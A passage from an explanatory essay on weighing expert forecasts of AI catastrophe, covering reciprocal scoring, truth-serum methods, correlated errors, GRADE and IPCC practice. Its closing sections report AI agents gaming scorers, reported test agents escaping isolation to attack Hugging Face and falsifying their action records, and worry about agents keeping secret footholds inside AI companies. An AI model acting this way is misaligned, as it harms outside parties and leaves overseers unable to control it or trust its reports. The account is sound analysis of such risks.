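Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of calculation as dangerous because, when billions of lives are at stake, a made-up 1% can justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. The calculation also depends just as much on the claim that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth, and the surveys contain no evidence for that. Another reader of their essay argued that AI risk lacks a clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, and then judge a deflection programme against that estimate. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it isn't obvious what a future without any precautions would look like. An expert who says 1% may mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but she expects governments to deal with it. If the official takes the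 second expert's 1% as a reason to do nothing, the estimate no longer holds, because it assumed that governments would act.

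## Scoring experts when the outcome is not available

The XPT's organisers wanted to reward good forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but it was impractical to make participants wait that long for payment. The organisers needed a score that does not depend on the outcome. Such scores compare a person's answers with other people's answers, or with her own answers to related questions. If one of these scores also identified the people most likely to be right, the official could use it to weight experts' forecasts of extinction.

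### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about the years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its basic form, an organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and pays each person for predicting the median of the other team's forecasts. If forecaster $i$ answers $f_i$ and the other team's median is $m$, her penalty is

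$$(f_i - m)^2$$

and the people with the smallest penalties earn the most. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three settle on one of these answers, none gains by changing hers. To rule out the first two, the researchers assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone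 expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, because the XPT's participants argued for months and still disagreed by orders of magnitude.

Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster gains nothing from using evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But large teams don't help when the evidence is confidential. An employee of an AI company who had seen an alarming unpublished test result would get a better score by ignoring it.

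#### An experiment with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved at the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would each win \$100. In another, the prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, the researchers would draw the winners at random.

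The researchers measured each person's squared errors on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so lower scores are better:

| Group | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for predicting the panel | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as paying for accuracy, and both did significantly better than random prizes. When the researchers scored the whole range each person gave, not just the middle estimate, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61), a statistically significant difference.

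This is encouraging, but the panel's members were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the people predicting the panel's forecasts could expect them to stay close to reality. A panel forecasting extinction by 2100 has no such incentive to be accurate.

The participants may also have thought little about the superforecaster panel. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median was about 122,000 and the accuracy group's was 118,000, while the panel's was 75,000. People whose prize depended on the panel's forecasts seem to have answered much as they would have if it had depended on the outcome. That is good for honesty, but we learn less from the experiment about what happens when people seriously try to predict others' answers.

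#### Two teams and a pandemic

The researchers also tried the method on questions that nobody can ever resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. At most one of these futures could happen, so the forecasts for the others could never be checked against an outcome.

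The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A bundle of mask mandates, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order came top, with more than 40,000 lives saved. Later studies supported some parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but conflicted with others, including the high place of stay-at-home orders. However, the tournament's stay-at-home order was stricter than most of those that American states issued.

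The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked against outcomes, and they were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2021 was close to 110,000, a forecaster who correctly expected more than 300,000 deaths would have lost money by saying so.

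### Better predictors and lower estimates in the XPT

The XPT used a different version. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and only the predictions affected their reciprocal scores. The people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the group as a whole:

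| Median forecast for 2100 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring domain experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, better predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources, not only AI.

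If the official kept only the top-scoring experts, her estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would fall from 3% to 0.24%, below the superforecasters' median. That is a very large change to base on five people. She would need to know why good predictors gave low estimates.

One possibility is that they are simply better forecasters. Hadshar cites evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also tend to be accurate on short-run questions, and thinks this might extend to long-run ones. But if low estimates came from general forecasting skill, the participants who did best on the resolved questions should have given lower estimates as well, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no such correlation. (With only 38 questions, it could easily have missed a weak one.)

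Superforecasters may also have scored better than experts because they were familiar with one another's thinking. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and their advantage came from being better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that familiarity may explain the superforecasters' advantage, though it explains less about why the top-scoring experts were also less worried than other experts.

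That could happen if people assume that others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the XPT results, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. Suppose the true median is 3%, Lena believes 0.3% and Marco believes 30%. Each person's guess at the median falls halfway between the true median and their own estimate, so Lena predicts 1.65% and Marco 16.5%. Lena is wrong by 1.35 percentage points and Marco by 13.5, so his squared error is 100 times hers.

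Lena and Marco started equally far from the median in ratio terms and made the same mistake about other people. Lena scores better only because probabilities cannot go far below 3%. When predictions are scored in percentage points, people with low estimates will tend to score best even if they understand others no better than anyone else. Scoring the logarithms of the probabilities would reduce this bias, though people whose own views are close to the median would still have an advantage.

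### Answers that are more popular than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also asks people about one another, but it does not simply reward agreement. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share who actually choose answer $k$, $y_{ik}$ the share that respondent $i$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. If respondent $i$ chooses answer $k$, her score is

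$$S_i = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_{ij}}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The second is higher the more accurately she predicted the share of each answer, and its maximum is zero.

Honest answers have the best expected score because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. People who loved a film usually predict a larger share of fans than people who hated it do. They therefore expect the average prediction of that share to be too low, so they expect to score best by answering "I loved it". The proof requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and then use Bayes' rule to update those beliefs on their own opinion. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online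 surveys.

Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and others later proposed a simpler version called choice-matching. A respondent's score depends partly on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's choices. If she expects people who share her real opinion to predict best, she has no reason to report a different one.

#### When the majority is wrong

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec published with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy in 2017, asks each expert for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. To find the right answer, the analyst picks the one that got more votes than the experts predicted on average.

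Suppose we ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and they predict on average that 80% will say yes. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra and that many people get this wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 76% |
| No | 40% | 24% |

The rule picks "no" because it is surprisingly popular, even though the majority said yes. Bayesian truth serum also scores the minority higher, giving about 0.51 to each person who said no and about −0.34 to each who said yes.

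The argument behind the rule is short. Let $s_T$ be the share of people who would say "no" if "no" is correct, and $s_F$ the share who would say it if it is wrong. As long as people have some evidence about the truth, $s_T$ is larger than $s_F$. A respondent who is not certain gives "no" a probability $q$ of being correct and should predict a share of

$$q\,s_T + (1-q)\,s_F$$

which is less than $s_T$. If "no" really is correct, the actual share is $s_T$, so it is higher than people predicted. This requires respondents to agree on $s_T$ and $s_F$, meaning that they disagree about the facts but not about how the facts influence votes.

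Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions with known answers, including American state capitals, general knowledge, diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

#### Why catastrophe is a poor fit

The rule works well for state capitals because some people know the answer and also know what everyone else gets wrong. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. If the official asked for a yes or no, someone who puts the risk at 30% and someone who puts it at 0.001% would both say no. She could instead ask whether the risk is above 10%, but then the result would depend on the threshold she chose.

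The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, so its result would also depend on how well each side knows the other's opinions. Suppose 30% of researchers say that the risk is above 10%. They predict that 70% of all researchers will say so, while the other researchers predict only 10%. The average prediction is 28%, so the rule picks "above 10%". If the less worried researchers had predicted 15%, the average would have been 31.5% and the rule would have picked the opposite answer, even though nothing about AI had changed. If everyone had just read a survey reporting the 30% figure, they would all predict it correctly and the rule would give no answer.

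### Coherence and consistency

An analyst can also check whether one person's answers are consistent. Suppose Nadia puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She sees two mutually exclusive routes to it, and gives 3% to AI systems escaping human control and 4% to people misusing them. If she thinks there are no other routes, her answers are inconsistent, because the two routes add up to 7% rather than 10%.

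The usual measure of incoherence is the distance between a person's probabilities and the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. If $p_j$ are her answers and $c_j$ are the probabilities in a coherent set, it is

$$d = \min_{c}\sum_j (p_j - c_j)^2$$

For Nadia, the nearest coherent answers are 9%, 4% and 5%. Each differs from her answer by one percentage point, so $d$ is 0.0003. Replacing her answers with these is certain to reduce the sum of her squared errors by 0.0003, whether a catastrophe happens by either route or not at all. So an analyst can improve forecasts slightly without knowing the outcome, and can give less weight to people who need large corrections.

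Checking for coherence only works on each forecaster's individual answers. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This doesn't show that any superforecaster was incoherent, because the difference might come from causes that the XPT did not list, or because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

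The questions also have to match exactly. In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters gave a median 1% probability of extinction by 2100 if AI that can fully substitute for human labour arrives by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI, without that condition, had been 0.225%. Hadshar concludes that the condition more than quadrupled their estimate of AI risk. But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not name a cause of extinction, so some of the increase could come from other risks.

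#### Repeating a question

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index measures whether a judge distinguishes between different cases and gives the same answer when a case comes up again. Suppose she judges $n$ cases $r$ times each. If $x_{jk}$ is her $k$th judgement of case $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ her average for that case and $\bar{x}$ her overall average, the index is

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\dfrac{r}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_{j}(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(r-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{j}\sum_{k}(x_{jk}-\bar{x}_j)^2}$$

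The numerator measures discrimination and the denominator measures inconsistency. Suppose Olga and Pavel both read descriptions of three AI systems and estimate the chance that each system will evade human control. A few months later, they see the same descriptions among many others.

| | System A | System B | System C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 10%, then 12% | 40%, then 44% | 80%, then 74% | 234 |
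| Pavel | 30%, then 50% | 40%, then 60% | 60%, then 40% | 0.33 |

Pavel's answers vary more between readings of the same description than between systems, so he is probably guessing. The official has good reason to discount him. Her reason for trusting Olga is weaker, because Olga might be judging the systems by the length of their descriptions. That would also give Olga a very high score, even if length has nothing to do with risk.

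The index also needs many comparable cases, and human extinction is only one. An analyst could ask about it under different conditions, such as slow and rapid AI progress, and repeat the questions later. But an expert who has publicly put the risk at 10% will probably remember that number, so giving the same answer again would only be evidence of her memory.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

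Suppose two teams of five forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nine of the ten rely on the same mistaken assumption. Rosa has noticed the mistake, and the evidence, correctly interpreted, supports her estimate of 20%. Her team's answers are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%, and the other team's are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%.

Both medians are 2%. Under basic reciprocal scoring, Rosa's squared error is 324 squared percentage points, and nobody else's is above 4. If the official gives each person a weight proportional to $1/(1+e^2)$, where $e$ is the error in percentage points, Rosa's share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 0.05%. This lowers the mean from 4% to 2.1%, which is further from the truth.

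Rosa may not even report 20%. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about the prize for matching the others. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of these two motives, $T$ is her estimate of the truth and $G$ is what she expects the others to say on average, her best report is

$$f=\frac{aT+bG}{a+b}$$

If Rosa expects the others to say 2% and the two motives are equally strong, she will report 11%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will report 6.5%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes because they encourage effort, and large prizes do no harm when forecasters expect others to agree with them. But a larger prize gives a forecaster who knows that the others are wrong a stronger reason to hide what she knows.

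Rosa does better under the XPT's version. She can give her own forecast as 20%, predict that the others will say 2%, and get an excellent score. But someone who believed 90% for no good reason could do the same. The surprisingly popular rule has a similar problem. If Rosa says that the risk is above 10% and nobody else expected anyone to say so, her answer is surprisingly popular, but so is any odd belief whose holders know how few people share it. Coherence scores don't help either, since all ten people could be perfectly coherent.

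#### What defenders claim for these scores

Supporters of reciprocal scoring acknowledge that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a "silver standard", as opposed to the gold standard of accuracy on real outcomes. They advise trusting the scores only where there is evidence that they reduce noise or bias, or predict things that analysts can check. They still favour using the scores, arguing that forecasters who never face consequences have little reason to work hard or be honest, and that a score available within days gives them one.

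There is modest evidence that reciprocal scoring increases effort. In the 2021 experiment, the median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 when prizes were for accuracy and 37 when they were random. The evidence on honesty is mixed. After the pandemic tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

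This is much stronger support for using the scores to decide which experts to pay than for using them to decide which experts to believe. For AI catastrophe, nobody has yet shown that the scores pass the tests that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set.

The official could still use a variant that Karger and colleagues describe, in which forecasters predict what members of each rival school of thought will say. Hugo, the safety researcher who wanted to exclude people who "do not understand alignment", would have to predict the sceptics' forecasts, and they would have to predict his. Someone who does this badly probably doesn't understand the other side well enough to dismiss it. This test, unlike Hugo's, doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed claim about AI.

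## Weighing the evidence instead of the experts

When nine out of ten forecasters rely on the same assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. The official can estimate how much shared assumptions reduce the value of a large survey. She can also put the opinions aside and examine the studies behind them, as doctors do when they write treatment guidelines.

### One study, many opinions

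Suppose the official starts with a 1% probability that AI will cause some particular disaster. Ten experts then each tell her they have seen evidence that doubles the odds. If they saw ten unrelated pieces of evidence, she should double the odds ten times, which takes her to 91%. If they all read the same paper, she should double the odds only once, which takes her to 2%. As with the two experts who watched a coin being flipped, she can't work out which is right from the probabilities alone.

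Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let every expert's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ of $n$ experts then comes from $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

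With $m$ independent experts, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, the effective number of experts used earlier for the summit survey.

ESPAI's December 2024 round had 1,489 answers to the question about extinction. If the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent ones:

| Correlation of errors | 59 experts are worth | 1,489 experts are worth |
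|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,489 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is her own, and $\rho$ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging more answers shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part, so the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many people answer. The usual margin of error leaves out the shared part. With 1,489 answers and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, the true standard error of the mean is about 12 times what the usual formula gives.

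Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk, since measuring it would require knowing the experts' errors. The correlation affects both the margin of error and how far the official should move from her starting point. In Kahn's model, the same factor determines how much weight each expert's log odds should get. Suppose an event has an even chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and two well-calibrated experts then put it at 70% and 80%. The aggregate is 90% if their errors are uncorrelated, but 76% if the correlation is 0.95.

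Forecasting methods can overlap in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. It treats this agreement as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. But prediction market traders can read the surveys and the models, so their errors may be related. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would count as only one and a half independent methods.

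The same work recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. If they disagree about facts, the official can look at the evidence herself, but she needs a way to judge how good it is.

### Grading studies as doctors do

Many medical guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers collect the studies on a question and rate their certainty in the combined result as high, moderate, low or very low. *Vinegar Consumption and Health*, a review that uses GRADE, explains that "high" means strong confidence that the estimate is close to the true effect, while "very low" means that the true effect probably differs a lot from the estimate.

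Reviewers first rate evidence from randomised trials as high and evidence from observational studies as low, then lower the rating if they find any of five problems. The table's definitions follow *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a plan for a medical review, and the last column gives a comparable problem in AI research.

| Reason to lower the rating | In medicine | In research on AI |
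|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design, conduct or analysis distort its result | A company tests its own model and chooses which scores to report |
| Imprecision | A small sample or noisy measurements leave a wide range of possible effects | A benchmark has only 15 problems |
| Inconsistency | Studies get very different results | A training method reduces lying in one model and increases it in another |
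| Indirectness | The participants, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question | Researchers study today's chatbots to learn about much more capable systems |
| Publication bias | Positive results reach journals more often than negative ones | Researchers don't write up failed attempts to make a model misbehave |

Reviewers can also raise the rating. *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* lists a very large effect and an effect that grows with the dose as reasons to do so.

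Indirectness is the hardest of these problems to avoid in AI safety because nobody can run an experiment on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. In medicine, a researcher who lacks data on children can usually run a trial on children.

GRADE makes reviewers state their reasons, but it leaves them a lot of freedom. Many of them measure inconsistency with $I^2$, the share of the variation between studies' results that chance does not explain. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility* treats anything above 25% as a sign of possible inconsistency, while *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution* lowers the rating only at 75% or more. A set of studies with an $I^2$ of 50% could therefore lose a level for inconsistency in the first review but not in the second.

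These checks also need several studies to compare, and even in medicine there are often few. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, cite a finding about the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. Three-quarters of its meta-analyses that allow for real differences between studies included fewer than five studies. Questions about alignment may have only one good study, so a reviewer cannot check for inconsistency or publication bias.

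### What to do with a grade

Suppose two studies measure how much a training method reduces the rate at which an AI system lies. A small, careful study finds a reduction of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. A large study by the company that sells the method finds a reduction of 30 points, with a standard error of 2. The official thinks that the company's study is worse, and she could deal with it in several ways:

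| Treatment of the company's study | Combined reduction (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 26.0 | 1.8 |
| Half its usual weight | 23.3 | 1.9 |
| Correction for its estimated bias | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| Exclusion | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The first row uses ordinary meta-analysis, which weights each result by one over the square of its standard error. The company's study gets four times the weight of the other because it is more precise. But its standard error measures only random error, and a large study can have a small standard error and still be wrong.

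#### Exclusion

Leaving out bad studies is simple and easier to defend than excluding people, because anyone can read a study's methods and check whether they broke a rule. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) objects that any threshold for inclusion is arbitrary and can throw away useful evidence. A threshold also does nothing about flaws in the studies that pass. If a review of alignment research admitted only direct evidence about future systems, it would have no studies to include.

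#### Quality scores as weights

A gentler option is to multiply each study's weight by a quality score. *Mastering meta‐analysis in Microsoft Excel with MetaXL add‐in* explains how to do this with a "quality effects" model, on the grounds that better studies deserve more influence.

The statisticians Sander Greenland and Keith O'Rourke made the main case against weighting studies by quality scores in 2001. A score adds up points for many different features of a study, and the features that matter vary from one subject to another. They also argued that scores make bad weights even if a single number could capture quality. Giving a flawed study less weight still leaves the combined estimate biased, which is worth accepting only if the gain in precision makes up for the bias.

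In the example, halving the weight of the company's study moves the estimate by less than three points. If both studies exaggerated the benefit, no set of weights could correct the estimate, because every weighted average lies between 10 and 30. Turner and colleagues make the related criticism that quality scores ignore the direction of a bias. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether the study's result is too high or too low.

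Scales also differ in which studies they rate as good. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues used 25 published scales to separate high-quality from low-quality trials among 17 that compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older form in surgical patients. With six of the scales, the newer form was significantly better only in the low-quality trials. With seven others, it was better only in the high-quality trials, and with the remaining 12, the results were similar in both groups. The choice of scale could therefore have determined whether a reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials recommended the newer form.

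It did seem to matter whether the people who assessed patients knew which drug each had received. When they knew, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by an average of 35%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%. Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should look at such features of a trial one at a time.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, replied that the comparison was unfair to them because it included their 1991 checklist, which they had since changed. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that newer checklists agree with one another. Individual features of a trial are not always reliable guides either. *Quality of studies included* mentions a later analysis of 276 trials in which double blinding was not associated with effect size.

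#### Correcting for bias

Turner and colleagues prefer to estimate each study's bias and subtract it. They first write down the exact question, then describe an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws. Differences between the real study and its ideal version cause internal bias, and those between the ideal version and the question cause external bias, which corresponds to GRADE's indirectness.

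Assessors estimate the size of each bias and how unsure they are about it. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, they gave ranges that they considered twice as likely to contain the bias as not. If study $i$ has result $y_i$ and standard error $s_i$, and its total bias has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\mu_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+v_i+\tau^2}$$

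where $\tau^2$ is any variation between the studies that remains unexplained. Suppose an assessor thinks that the company's study exaggerates the benefit by about 12 points, and probably by between 6 and 18. The corrected result is 18 points. Its variance rises from 4 to 40, because the assessor's uncertainty adds $6^2$, so the study now gets less weight than the small one. With $\tau^2$ at zero, this gives the 12.3 points in the table.

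Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent an immune reaction that can harm later babies. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. The official British assessment had based its main conclusions on just the two studies judged most relevant. Correcting all eight for bias made the estimated benefit about 10% larger and almost tripled its variance. If the assessors judged the biases correctly, the uncorrected result had looked much more certain than it was.

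Excluding a study is an extreme case of this method. An assessor who considers a study of adults irrelevant to a question about children can give a very wide range for its bias, which reduces the study's weight almost to zero.

The official still depends on expert opinion, since the biases are estimates too. If the assessors all make the same mistake, averaging their answers won't remove it. But the assessors are answering narrower questions than "How likely is extinction?", and someone who disagrees with the result can identify the correction she would change.

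### Evidence and agreement in large assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, covers far too many studies to correct each one. It asks its authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement separately as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. When they are confident enough, they can also state a probability in words with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

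Rating evidence and agreement separately helps when experts' views are correlated. If a thousand researchers agree because they have all read the same three papers, agreement is high but the evidence is limited. The evidence on extinction from AI is limited and agreement is low, so authors who followed the IPCC's rules would probably decline to give a probability.

Under the IPCC's procedures, authors must describe differing views that have significant scientific support. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. If they cannot reach consensus, the procedures require an explanation of the differing views, and a dissenting government can ask for its view to be recorded. Governments' approval makes the summary hard for them to dismiss later, but requiring well-supported statements can leave out the worst cases. In its 2007 report, the IPCC excluded future rapid changes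 in ice-sheet flow from its main sea-level projections because researchers couldn't yet model them well. A similar rule for AI could exclude most of the risks that worry safety researchers.

The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition came out in February, is the closest equivalent for AI. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report mostly describes in ordinary prose how strong the evidence is and where it is missing. It says that experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and it does not combine their views into one figure. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers decide the content, so a dissenting government has less power than it would in the IPCC.

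Prose is better than a label for explaining why experts disagree. But a reader who learns that "some experts" consider an outcome plausible cannot tell whether that means a twentieth of them or half. It would help to put the IPCC's two ratings and the distribution of answers from a survey next to each such statement.

### Two findings about alignment

Suppose the official wants to know whether alignment is tractable, meaning whether developers will be able to make AI systems much more capable than today's reliably do what the developers intend. There is no agreed test for this, but researchers have produced evidence. Two findings from August 2026 seem to point in opposite directions.

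#### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct other AI models. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each behaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden.

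For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour rather than just found tricks for particular tests.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours that people worked on. But, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the top score will on average be too high by more than two and a half standard deviations of those errors.

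A further experiment is closer to the official's question. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result was 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system had therefore improved a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this kind of audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well it did.

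All of this evidence is indirect because the researchers studied only failures they could measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could produce convincing work on these parts with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

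The researchers also detected cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring might miss agents that hid their cheating better.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

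In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions.

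There is a clear risk of bias. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about \$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

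It is unclear which way these biases run. METR worried that Sol's summaries might be too charitable about the agents' deception, but also might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The central facts are better supported, because the investigators had the messages themselves and could trace more than 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board to agents whose transcripts they had.

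The report is also indirect evidence about future systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour, but checking this was outside METR's remit. If the cause was a quirk of one model's training, the finding is weaker evidence about other systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to study how such motives arise from training and deployment. Such an investigation would make the evidence more direct.

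The strength of this evidence depends on the claim. One well-documented case is enough to show that the methods OpenAI used in July 2026 did not reliably prevent such behaviour. The report is much weaker evidence that more capable systems will behave the same way after developers have had time to respond.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that future agents might hide their tracks better, and that another jump of this size could lead them to try to maintain a secret presence inside an AI company. A reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that secrecy helped. If so, better tasks and scoring might prevent much of the problem. But a more capable system that tried just as hard would also be better at secrecy, so this explanation is only partly reassuring.

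#### How two careful graders could differ

Samir and Tessa grade the two findings as evidence about future systems. They agree on a starting grade of high for the experiment and low for the incident, which has no comparison group.

| Finding | Samir | Tessa |
|---|---|---|
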